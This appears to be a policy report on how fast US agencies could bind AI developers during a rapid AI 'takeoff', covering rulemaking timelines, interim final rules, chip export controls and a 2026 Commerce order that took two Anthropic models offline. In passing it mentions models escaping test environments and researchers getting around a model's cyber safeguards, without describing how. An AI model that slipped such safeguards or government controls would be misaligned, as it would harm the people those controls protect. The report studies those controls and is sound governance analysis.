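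How long a rule takes depends at least as much on the agency as on the method. In GAO's sample, the SEC's rules took just over a year on average, the Department of Transportation's just over three, the EPA's five and a half and the FDA's seven. Cato found that the office that runs Medicare, which issues many rules, typically took a little over a year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose rules usually meet strong resistance from industry, took about a decade, and Public Citizen's average for it was 12.5 years. OSHA's rule on silica dust took more than 19 years. A new AI regulator would face unfamiliar technical questions and wealthy opponents, so the Medicare office is probably a poor guide to its speed.

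These figures all stop at publication, so none is quite the time until a rule becomes binding. Adding the 60-day delay would raise Cato's median to 461 days, about three months longer than the longest of the three takeoff windows.

These counts all end by 2016. Public Citizen thought the process was getting slower, because rules finished in 2015 took an average of 3.4 years and those finished in the first half of 2016 took 3.8. More recent figures cover only parts of the process. White House review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, which counted 449 reviewed rules in 2025. *The Courts, the Calendar, and the Cost of Trump’s Regulatory Ambition*, by the consultancy Capstone, found that average and median review times in the first year of Trump's second term were only slightly shorter than in Biden's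 first year.

There may also be a long wait before any of these periods begin. The study *Handmaidens of the Legislature* found that after a statute passes, agencies routinely take years and sometimes decades to produce the first draft of a rule under it.

### The dispute over "ossification"

Many scholars of administrative law say that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies can't issue needed rules in a reasonable time. The word comes from a 1990 conference at Duke Law School, and Thomas McGarity made the case at length in a 1992 article.

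Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested the claim on every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990. If the thesis were right, rules should have been fewer and slower after 1976 than before. They found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of this, and the department could still issue many rules relatively quickly. In *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012), they extended the test to all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedures systematically held them back.

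The law professor Richard Pierce disagreed. In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he argued that the Yackees needed a standard for what counts as too slow, and he suggested two. The first is the deadlines Congress sets for rules, which agencies rarely meet. The second is expert opinion, and a great many people with expert knowledge of agencies' work regard ossification as a serious problem. I think the first is stronger because deadlines at least show how fast Congress wanted the rules, although Congress may set deadlines that no agency could meet under any procedure.

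The average time to finish a rule also leaves out rules that agencies never start. If an agency expects a ten-year fight over a rule and decides not to begin, that rule isn't included in the average.

It is hard to tell from how long a rule took what slowed it. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) points out that a draft may sit at the White House because of the review or because agency officials are still arguing about it. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* compared Public Citizen's data with a study of White House reviews. In the five years it sampled, formal review took only 3% to 9% of the total time for economically significant rules. Those figures exclude the time agencies spend preparing for the review, which nobody has measured well.

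Politics explains some of the delay. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) argues that agencies hurry to finish rules when the political climate suits them and wait when it doesn't. A Cato publication argues that agencies face too few barriers, citing the banking and health insurance laws that Congress passed in 2010. Between the end of that year and the end of 2012, the Obama administration completed 61 major rules under the two laws. This is good evidence that a determined government can speed up the ordinary procedure. But a rule for a fast takeoff would have to be ready in well under a year, and the same Cato publication warns that faster rules tend to have worse analysis.

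The White House has recently complained about ossification too. In October 2025 OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark, blamed it for slowing the administration's agenda, according to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). His memo, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, set a presumptive limit of 28 days for reviews of deregulatory rules, or 14 days where the agency considers the existing rule plainly unlawful, and waived some of the usual analysis. Experts who spoke to Government Executive (2026) thought the administration had exaggerated how much it had deregulated, but agreed that it had changed how agencies make and repeal rules.

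The memo doesn't cover new restrictions such as an AI testing rule, but a president could extend the same treatment to them, since the White House set the limits.

### What AI could shorten

If drafting and analysis take most of the time, AI tools might help more than a change in procedure would. The administration has started trying them. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Trump Regulatory Policy* (2025) lists an attempt by the Department of Government Efficiency to use language models to find and remove regulations, and describes the results as "far from clear". ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. In 2009, department officials told GAO that the stage after the comment period alone took about a year and a half.

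AI could also sort comments, group duplicates and draft answers. But it also makes comments easier to write, so an agency might save time on each one and receive many more. Agencies had this problem before language models were common. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments in a 2017 rulemaking on internet regulation were fake.

If AI cut the time for all the drafting and answering in the hurried schedule to zero, the total would fall from 168 days to 117, still longer than the three-month window. If the president also issued an emergency order to shorten the final delay, the total would fall to 87 days, and the rule would bind developers four days before the takeoff ended.

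Most of the remaining time is waiting time that exists for people outside the agency. Companies need time to read a proposal and find its mistakes. They could use AI for this too, which might justify a shorter comment period, but a judge would have to accept that argument. A language model also can't supply data that nobody has collected, such as how often a new kind of model escapes its test environment. And someone with legal authority still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and defend the decision in court, which would be harder if the preamble contained an invented citation.

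### China's faster rules

China's agencies have produced binding AI rules much faster than the American averages. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It published the final version on 13 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft appeared.

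Its rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took longer. The regulator published a draft on 27 December 2025, and the rules took effect 200 days later, on 15 July 2026. Both rulemakings would fit within a one-year takeoff but not a three-month one, and neither figure includes the time officials spent writing the draft.

The required waiting periods in China aren't much shorter. Its ministries generally have to take comments for 30 days and then wait 30 days after publication, with exceptions for matters such as national security. Most of the difference is in how long the work between those periods takes. The regulator finished the generative AI measures only 64 days after comments closed. Chinese courts can't strike down a ministry's rule, so officials had less reason to spend months building a record for judges. They had also recently written rules on recommendation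 algorithms and synthetic media, and could reuse parts of them.

The regulator changed the generative AI draft during those 64 days. It dropped a requirement that companies retrain a model within three months to stop it from repeating prohibited output, and it exempted developers who don't offer their services to the public in China. In a fast takeoff, that exemption could matter more than the speed of the rulemaking, because the measures wouldn't cover a company that used its most capable model only for its own research.

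## Interim final rules and other rules issued without prior comment

US agencies can sometimes issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. If the Commerce Department did this with the hypothetical testing rule, and still spent 30 days on drafting, 14 days on a single White House review and 3 days on printing, developers would have to comply after 47 days instead of 168. That is fast enough for a three-month takeoff and would meet the 90-day deadline in the AI Kill Switch Act. The department could bind anyone within two weeks only if the text was almost ready when the emergency began.

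A rule issued without prior comment is usually an interim final rule. The agency puts it into effect without proposing it first and may revise it after reading the comments. The agency needs a legal ground for skipping the proposal, but only some grounds require it to show urgency.

### The legal grounds

When agencies issue rules without prior comment, they most often rely on the good cause exception in the Administrative Procedure Act. It applies when prior comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The Act doesn't define these terms, and agencies often cite more than one. In 2012 GAO found that they typically used "impracticable" when a statutory deadline left too little time, "unnecessary" for technical corrections, and "contrary to the public interest" for emergencies.

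These grounds are hard to separate in practice. In 2021 four agencies issued an interim rule to protect patients from surprise medical bills. They conceded that they might have completed an ordinary rulemaking before the protections began in January 2022, but said this would have left insurers and hospitals too little time to prepare. According to GAO's August 2026 study of rules issued without a proposal, the agencies also argued that patients might put off care while they waited. An agency responding to a fast takeoff would probably make both kinds of argument.

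The Act also exempts some categories of rules whether or not they are urgent, including rules on grants, benefits and contracts, rules on an agency's own procedure, and rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. The last category could cover some AI measures, but a link to another country isn't always enough. In November 2018 the Trump administration relied on the foreign affairs exemption, along with good cause, for a rule that denied asylum to people who crossed the southern border outside official entry points. A federal judge blocked the rule ten days after it took effect. The appeals court agreed that the government hadn't shown why its negotiations with Mexico required it to skip comment.

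Congress can write an exemption from notice and comment into a particular statute. The CARES Act required the Small Business Administration to issue rules without the usual notice for the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent small firms money to cover wages. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control rules from the comment requirement and also from the usual form of judicial review, which helps explain why the US government's fastest rules on AI have been export controls.

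Agencies use a separate procedure, the direct final rule, for uncontroversial changes. The agency publishes a rule that takes effect on a stated date unless someone submits an adverse comment, in which case the agency must withdraw it. This procedure would be nearly useless for a contested AI rule, because a single company could stop the rule with a serious objection.

### What the agency still has to do

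An agency that skips the proposal still needs a complete text of the rule and a statute that authorises it. It must also send the rule to Congress before it takes effect. If the agency relies on good cause, it must print a brief explanation with the rule. The White House normally reviews significant interim rules. In an emergency, however, Clinton's order requires agencies to follow its procedures only as far as practicable, so they can shorten the cost-benefit analysis.

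If the rule requires companies to submit reports, the White House can give the forms emergency approval, which lasts up to 180 days. Good cause can also remove the waiting periods after publication, so an agency that has it can make a rule binding on the day it is published. How long the process takes depends almost entirely on how fast the agency can write the rule and get the White House to agree.

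### How often agencies skip the proposal

GAO counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 128 of these (11%) without a prior proposal, 116 as interim final rules and 12 as direct final rules. Eleven of the direct final rules came from the Department of Energy, which has its own statutory procedure for energy-efficiency standards. Agencies received no comments on the 12 direct final rules that they considered serious enough to withdraw a rule.

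| Ground for skipping the proposal | Interim final rules that cited it, of 116 |
|---|---|
| Good cause | 82 |
| A statute other than the Administrative Procedure Act | 53 |
| An exempt category, such as grants or foreign affairs | 17 |

Of the 82 rules that cited good cause, 75 claimed that prior comment would be contrary to the public interest, 53 that it would be impracticable and 13 that it would be unnecessary. Only three of the 116 rules relied on the military and foreign affairs exemption, and five gave no reason. The figures add up to more than 116 because many rules cited several grounds.

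The 11% probably undercounts major rules issued without a proposal, because GAO included only those that agencies had labelled interim or direct final. Its 2012 study covered all kinds of final rules and found that about 35% of the major rules published from 2003 to 2010 had no proposal. The difference between the two percentages is therefore weak evidence that agencies now skip the proposal less often. Agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules without a proposal in the 2012 study, close to the 71% in the later one.

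The pandemic accounts for much of the total. Agencies issued 45 of the 128 rules in 2020 and 24 in 2021, compared with between two and ten in other years. GAO classed 55 as responses to COVID-19, and agencies cited good cause for 41 of them. Thirty of the 55 implemented the Paycheck Protection Program, so they provided loans rather than restricting what companies could do.

Agencies did less analysis when they moved quickly. They described the economic effects of 85 of the 128 rules (66%), but only 18 of the 55 pandemic rules (33%). Among interim rules issued before or after the public health emergency, the share was 93%.

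Agencies asked for comments afterwards on 115 of the 116 interim rules and received them on 109. But they had not replaced 64 of the rules with a later final rule, so many "interim" rules stay in force. When agencies did issue a later rule, they nearly always showed that they had considered the comments. GAO didn't assess whether any of the agencies' claims of good cause were valid.

### From the event to the rule

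The dates in GAO's list allow a rough estimate of how long agencies took to issue some of the rules after the events that prompted them, though GAO didn't measure this itself. These examples aren't a representative sample, and each estimate depends on which event one counts from.

| Interim rule | Starting event | Publication | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Paycheck Protection Program rule | CARES Act signed, 27 March 2020 | 15 April 2020 | 19 |
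| Power to suspend entry to the US on health grounds | Health emergency declared, 31 January 2020 | 24 March 2020 | 53 |
| Temporary changes to Medicare and Medicaid | Health emergency declared, 31 January 2020 | 6 April 2020 | 66 |
| Surprise medical bills | Act signed, 27 December 2020 | 13 July 2021 | 198 |
| Safety of underground gas storage | Aliso Canyon leak discovered, 23 October 2015 | 19 December 2016 | 423 |
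| Screening of air cargo data | Cargo bomb plot, October 2010 | 12 June 2018 | About 2,780 |

The loan rule reached the public even faster than the table suggests. The Small Business Administration posted it online on 2 April, six days after the president signed the act, and lenders began taking applications the next day. Congress had already decided the main terms of the programme, and nearly everyone affected wanted the money.

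The two safety rules are closer to what an AI agency would have to write, and they took much longer. Congress passed a statute on gas storage eight months after the California leak began, and the agency issued its rule six months later. Many airlines had been sharing cargo data voluntarily since soon after the 2010 plot, so officials had less reason to hurry. In both cases the agency cited good cause, although it had already taken far longer than an ordinary comment period.

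### How courts test good cause

Courts generally read the exception narrowly. The agency has to show that delaying the rule for comments would do harm, and judges are suspicious of an emergency that the agency created by waiting.

In January 2013 the Federal Communications Commission issued an interim rule to restrict subsidised captioned telephones, which display a caller's words for people with hearing loss. The commission claimed that rapid growth in their use might exhaust the fund that paid for them. The federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down in June 2014, in *Sorenson Communications v. FCC*. The judges accepted that an imminent financial collapse could be good cause, but found that the commission hadn't shown when the money would run out.

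The health department did better with an interim rule of 5 November 2021, which required vaccination for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. The department argued that issuing the rule before the winter flu season would prevent infections and deaths. Two lower courts blocked the rule in about half the states, but on 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 in *Biden v. Missouri* to let it take effect. The majority accepted the claim of good cause and rejected the argument that taking two months to prepare the 73-page rule showed it was not urgent.

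An AI agency would have some trouble meeting this test if it acted before any harm was visible. The health department could point to hospital admissions and deaths, but a prediction that AI research was about to accelerate might look more like the commission's forecast of an empty fund. An AI company's internal measurements could provide better evidence, but the agency would first have to obtain them.

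If a court finds no good cause, taking comments afterwards usually doesn't make the interim rule valid, but it can protect a later final rule. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld final rules that created exemptions from a requirement to cover contraception. The exemptions had started as interim rules, and the Court accepted the final versions because the interim rules had given the public all the information a proposal would have contained. An agency that regulates AI in a hurry would therefore have good reason to start on the final rule at once.

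### The workplace vaccination standard

Under an emergency procedure in its own governing statute, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue a temporary standard, without prior comment and with immediate effect, if workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. The published standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA is supposed to finish within six months. This is much faster than OSHA's ordinary rulemaking, which takes about a decade.

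On 9 September 2021 President Biden announced that OSHA would issue a standard making employers with at least 100 workers require either vaccination against COVID-19 or weekly tests. The standard would cover about 84 million people. OSHA sent a draft to the White House on 12 October, and the White House finished its review on 1 November. The standard appeared in the Federal Register on 5 November, 57 days after Biden's speech.

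The standard took effect that day, but employers had until 6 December to meet most of the requirements and until 4 January to start the tests. The first duties would therefore have taken 88 days to become binding. The appeals court in New Orleans suspended the standard on 6 November, one day after publication. Opponents had sued in many courts, and a lottery sent all the cases to the appeals court in Cincinnati, which lifted the suspension on 17 December. OSHA then promised not to penalise anyone before 10 January.

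The Supreme Court heard the case on 7 January 2022 and halted the standard by 6 votes to 3 on 13 January, three days after OSHA became able to penalise employers under it. The majority held that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, and that COVID-19 was mostly a general risk of daily life. The three dissenting justices replied that the virus spread in workplaces and that the statute plainly covered it. OSHA withdrew the standard on 26 January.

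The hospital rule is a useful comparison because it responded to the same emergency. Biden announced both measures in the same speech, the government published them on the same day, and the Supreme Court decided both cases on the same day. The hospital rule survived mainly because a majority thought the Medicare and Medicaid statutes allowed the health department to impose it. An agency that used a general workplace or consumer law to halt AI training would face the same question of whether the statute allowed it to act, even if the danger were real.

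The appeals court in New Orleans noted that OSHA had issued only ten emergency standards in fifty years, and that only one of the six challenged in court had survived.

### Export controls on AI chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has a firmer legal basis for controlling exports of AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. It doesn't have to show good cause, and companies have fewer ways to sue. But its rules mainly restrict exports and what happens to American technology abroad. They wouldn't stop a US company from using chips in its US data centres to speed up its own AI research.

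On 7 October 2022 the bureau released an interim final rule that restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Some of the equipment controls took effect that day. Limits on Americans who help Chinese chip factories took effect on 12 October, and the main chip controls on 21 October, 14 days after the release. The bureau set a comment deadline of 12 December, then extended it to 31 January 2023.

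The rule covered chips that combined high computing performance with very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia began selling China a version with slower connections. The bureau closed this gap with a new rule, which took effect in November 2023, about 13 months after the first. Chip experts might have spotted the problem in an ordinary comment period. But a published proposal would have given Chinese companies months to stockpile the chips, which is the main practical argument for skipping prior comment on export controls.

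The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. Commerce issued it as an interim final rule in the last week of Biden's presidency. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies and limits on how much computing power most other countries could buy. It also covered some model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies didn't have to comply with most of it until 15 May, 120 days after publication.

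Industry and allied governments objected. On 13 May, two days before the application date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it. The delay that gave companies time to prepare also allowed a new administration to drop the rule before the main duties began.

The rule's text stayed on the books for 555 days after the announcement, and companies couldn't be sure whether parts that restated older guidance still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. In November 2026, Commerce removed most of the rule, including the classification for model weights.

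Commerce can loosen controls just as quickly. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau and colleagues reported. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips.

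### Renting restricted chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced chips could still rent time on them in other countries. Commerce had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network didn't count as an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and nearby countries bought large numbers of chips and used them to serve Chinese customers.

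Members of Congress tried to close this gap with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let Commerce control remote access to technology if the commerce secretary determines that a foreign person's use of it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep congressional committees informed of planned rules but wouldn't need their approval. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, argued in his office's *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) that existing controls on physical exports didn't reach remote access.

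The bill had very little opposition in the House. A member introduced it on 7 April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it two days later by 51 to 0, according to the legislative tracker Open States. The full House didn't vote on it until nine months later, on 12 January 2026, when it passed by 369 to 22 after almost 14 minutes of debate, as Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reported. By mid-November it still hadn't become law, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

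The Commerce Department released an interim final rule on rented computing power on 15 November 2026 without first taking public comment. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Commerce filed it for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect. The public has 60 days to comment.

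The main new requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a licence for anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, and is less than half the amount that companies could have exported without a licence as a small order under the Diffusion Rule. The rule also requires a licence for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except by companies with US headquarters.

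New exports therefore came under the rule four days after its release. Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old terms. The four days don't include the drafting, and it is hard to say when that began. Commerce had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule 18 months earlier. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, which broke less than three weeks before the release, may have sped up the rule, but law firms were already expecting one.

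WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another client alert, questioned whether Commerce had the authority to issue the whole rule. Commerce had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The rule partly avoids this problem by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a new transfer, which the existing statute lets Commerce control. Commerce also maintains that some of these arrangements were already illegal under an October 2023 rule. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) pointed out that this surprised companies that had relied on the department's earlier advice.

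WilmerHale also found drafting problems. Existing data centres must get a licence if they provide "significant" computing power, but the rule doesn't define "significant" for that purpose or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. Companies can raise this in their comments, but the rule already binds them. They could also sue, but because the export-control statute limits judicial review, they would probably have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Some may prefer not to sue the agency that decides their licence applications.

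## Binding orders to named companies and operators

A letter from an agency to a single company can bind it the moment it arrives, whereas even Commerce's rule on rented chips took effect four days after its release. US agencies have issued orders to specific parties covering federal computer networks, fuel pipelines and airliners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent such an order to the AI company Anthropic, and two frontier models went offline worldwide within hours.

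### Why it is quicker to name the addressee

US law distinguishes general rules from orders to identified parties. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, a 1915 case about property taxes in Denver, the Supreme Court reasoned that a government can't hear each person when a rule affects thousands, so those people have to rely on their votes. People singled out on individual grounds have a stronger claim to a hearing. An agency that issues an order to one company can therefore skip the public comment period, but it may owe that company a warning and a chance to reply.

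In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Chicago officials could seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry they thought rotten without hearing the owner first, because the owner could sue later if the meat had been sound.

An order to one company also avoids other delays. It doesn't need White House review, which covers rules of general application, and the 60-day wait for major rules doesn't apply to a rule about a particular party. The agency doesn't have to wait for the Federal Register either, because a company that has received an order can't object that it wasn't published. The order is also easier to write than a general rule, because it can name the model instead of having to define "frontier model" in a way that catches the right systems.

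Without a statute behind it, though, such a letter is only a request.

### Cybersecurity directives to federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue an emergency directive when it knows of or reasonably suspects a threat to federal computer systems. Congress created this power in December 2015. The directives bind civilian federal agencies but not private companies, and they don't cover military or intelligence systems.

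On Sunday 13 December 2020, the security company FireEye revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program sold by SolarWinds. CISA issued Emergency Directive 21-01 that night, which required agencies to disconnect the affected versions immediately and report by noon on Monday that they had done so.

The hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers, had been spreading the code since March and had broken into nine federal agencies. CISA imposed the duty in less than a day, but the victims had taken about nine months to notice the attack.

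CISA moved just as fast on 25 September 2025, when Cisco disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in its firewalls. CISA's directive gave agencies until the end of the next day to collect forensic data from internet-facing devices, and until 30 September to unplug models that Cisco was about to stop supporting. Cisco and government investigators had been looking into the attacks since May. In November, CISA found that agencies had marked some devices as "patched" although they still ran vulnerable software, so even an order with a one-day deadline can take weeks to have its full effect.

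If an AI system turned out to be dangerous, CISA could probably use this power to make civilian agencies disconnect it within a day, but the developer could keep running it for everyone else.

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

On 7 May 2021 criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's computers, and the company shut down its network, which carries almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been responsible for pipeline security since 2001 but relied on voluntary guidelines.

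TSA's first compulsory cybersecurity directive took effect on 28 May, 21 days after the attack. It required the operators of about 100 critical pipelines to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator available around the clock, and compare their defences with TSA's guidelines within 30 days. A second directive took effect on 26 July and required specific technical protections.

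TSA could do this because its governing statute lets it issue a security directive without notice or comment when it finds that it must act immediately to protect transportation. A board of senior officials then reviews the directive, which lapses after 90 days unless the board ratifies it.

The second directive had some faults that a comment period might have caught. Companies complained that the measures it prescribed were suited to office networks and could disrupt the machinery that controls a pipeline. In July 2022 TSA replaced it with a version that set goals and let each company propose how to meet them.

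TSA kept the duties in force by reissuing the directives about once a year. It did not propose a permanent rule until 7 November 2024, 1,280 days after the attack. The proposal was not binding, and by then the temporary directives had governed pipelines for almost three and a half years.

### Grounding an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground aircraft by sending an emergency airworthiness directive straight to their operators. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of that type the next day. It approved an inspection procedure on 24 January, and the first planes returned to service two days later.

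| Order | Starting event | Order takes effect | Days from event | First duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds directive | Public disclosure, 13 Dec 2020 | 13 Dec 2020 | 0 | Disconnect the software |
| Cisco directive | Public disclosure, 25 Sept 2025 | 25 Sept 2025 | 0 | Check devices by the end of the next day |
| Boeing 737-9 grounding | Panel failure, 5 Jan 2024 | 6 Jan 2024 | 1 | Keep the aircraft on the ground |
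| First pipeline directive | Attack, 7 May 2021 | 28 May 2021 | 21 | Report incidents within 12 hours |
| Second pipeline directive | Attack, 7 May 2021 | 26 July 2021 | 80 | Adopt technical protections |

The fastest orders mostly required people to switch something off or stop using it. TSA took longer because it had to design new duties for an industry it had never regulated in this way. An order to halt an AI system would be much quicker to write than an order to make it safe.

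Stopping is also easier to manage when there is an agreed way to restart. The FAA certifies every airliner and already has inspectors who can judge a repair. In 2026, US law had no equivalent certificate for AI models.

### "Is informed" letters

The Commerce Department's version of a named order is the "is informed" letter. Its export regulations restrict some buyers and uses in general terms, but also let the department inform a particular company that a given item or transaction now needs a licence. Officials can give this notice orally if they follow it with a written one within two working days.

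Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department doesn't publish the letters, and it often follows them with a public rule. On 26 August 2022, for example, it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. The main chip controls in that October's interim final rule took effect 56 days after the letter.

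Commerce can withdraw the letters as easily as it sends them. In May 2025 it told the leading makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The company offered Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

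At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The letter also threatened criminal penalties, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

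Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Commerce bound the company three days after the launch. The government probably acted in less time than that once it had decided to, though nobody outside the administration can date the decision precisely. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a "frenzied process" among officials before the letter went out.

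The government and Anthropic disagreed about what had happened in those three days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyber weapon usable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also mentions reported requests that the company withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

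Anthropic thought the problem was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few simple, already known software flaws. After further tests, Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, could find the same flaws.

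The government may have had another motive. Hoefer (2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*) noted a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

Even with the facts settled, the two sides might still have disagreed about when a control is justified. Hoefer distinguished two tests. Under the first, which Anthropic relied on in its defence, a control is justified if the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't. Under the second, it is justified if the model has a dangerous capability at all. The second test would cover nearly every frontier model, but it is much easier to apply in a hurry. Hoefer also thought there was a serious argument for it, since a government can't take a capability back once it has spread.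 The second test is probably the only practical one when officials have to write an order in three days, so such orders will sometimes stop models that add little danger.

### How the controls ended

Opposition built up within days. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions (Freifeld, 2026). On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, sent him twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The questions included whether Commerce had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access.

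Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Among other claims, the company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported.

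The government withdrew its order before a judge could decide much of the case. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of US organisations, numbering more than 100 according to Bove. Tech Policy Press noted that the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the letter and one week after Legion sued. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. A court normally dismisses a request to vacate an order that no longer exists, so the withdrawal left Legion without the ruling it wanted.

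In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also promised officials earlier access to new models for testing. It added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although the filter also blocks more programming requests that are harmless.

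Commerce obtained all this in less than three weeks, without writing a rule. But the commitments cover one company, and the public had no say in them.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets Commerce send "is informed" letters about military-intelligence uses.

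Neither provision fits the order very well. Section 744.22 covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied to foreign nationals from any country. The Harvard essay also notes that Lutnick didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. On the emerging-technology power, the House members asked whether Commerce had first gone through the interagency and public-notice process set out in the same statute. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

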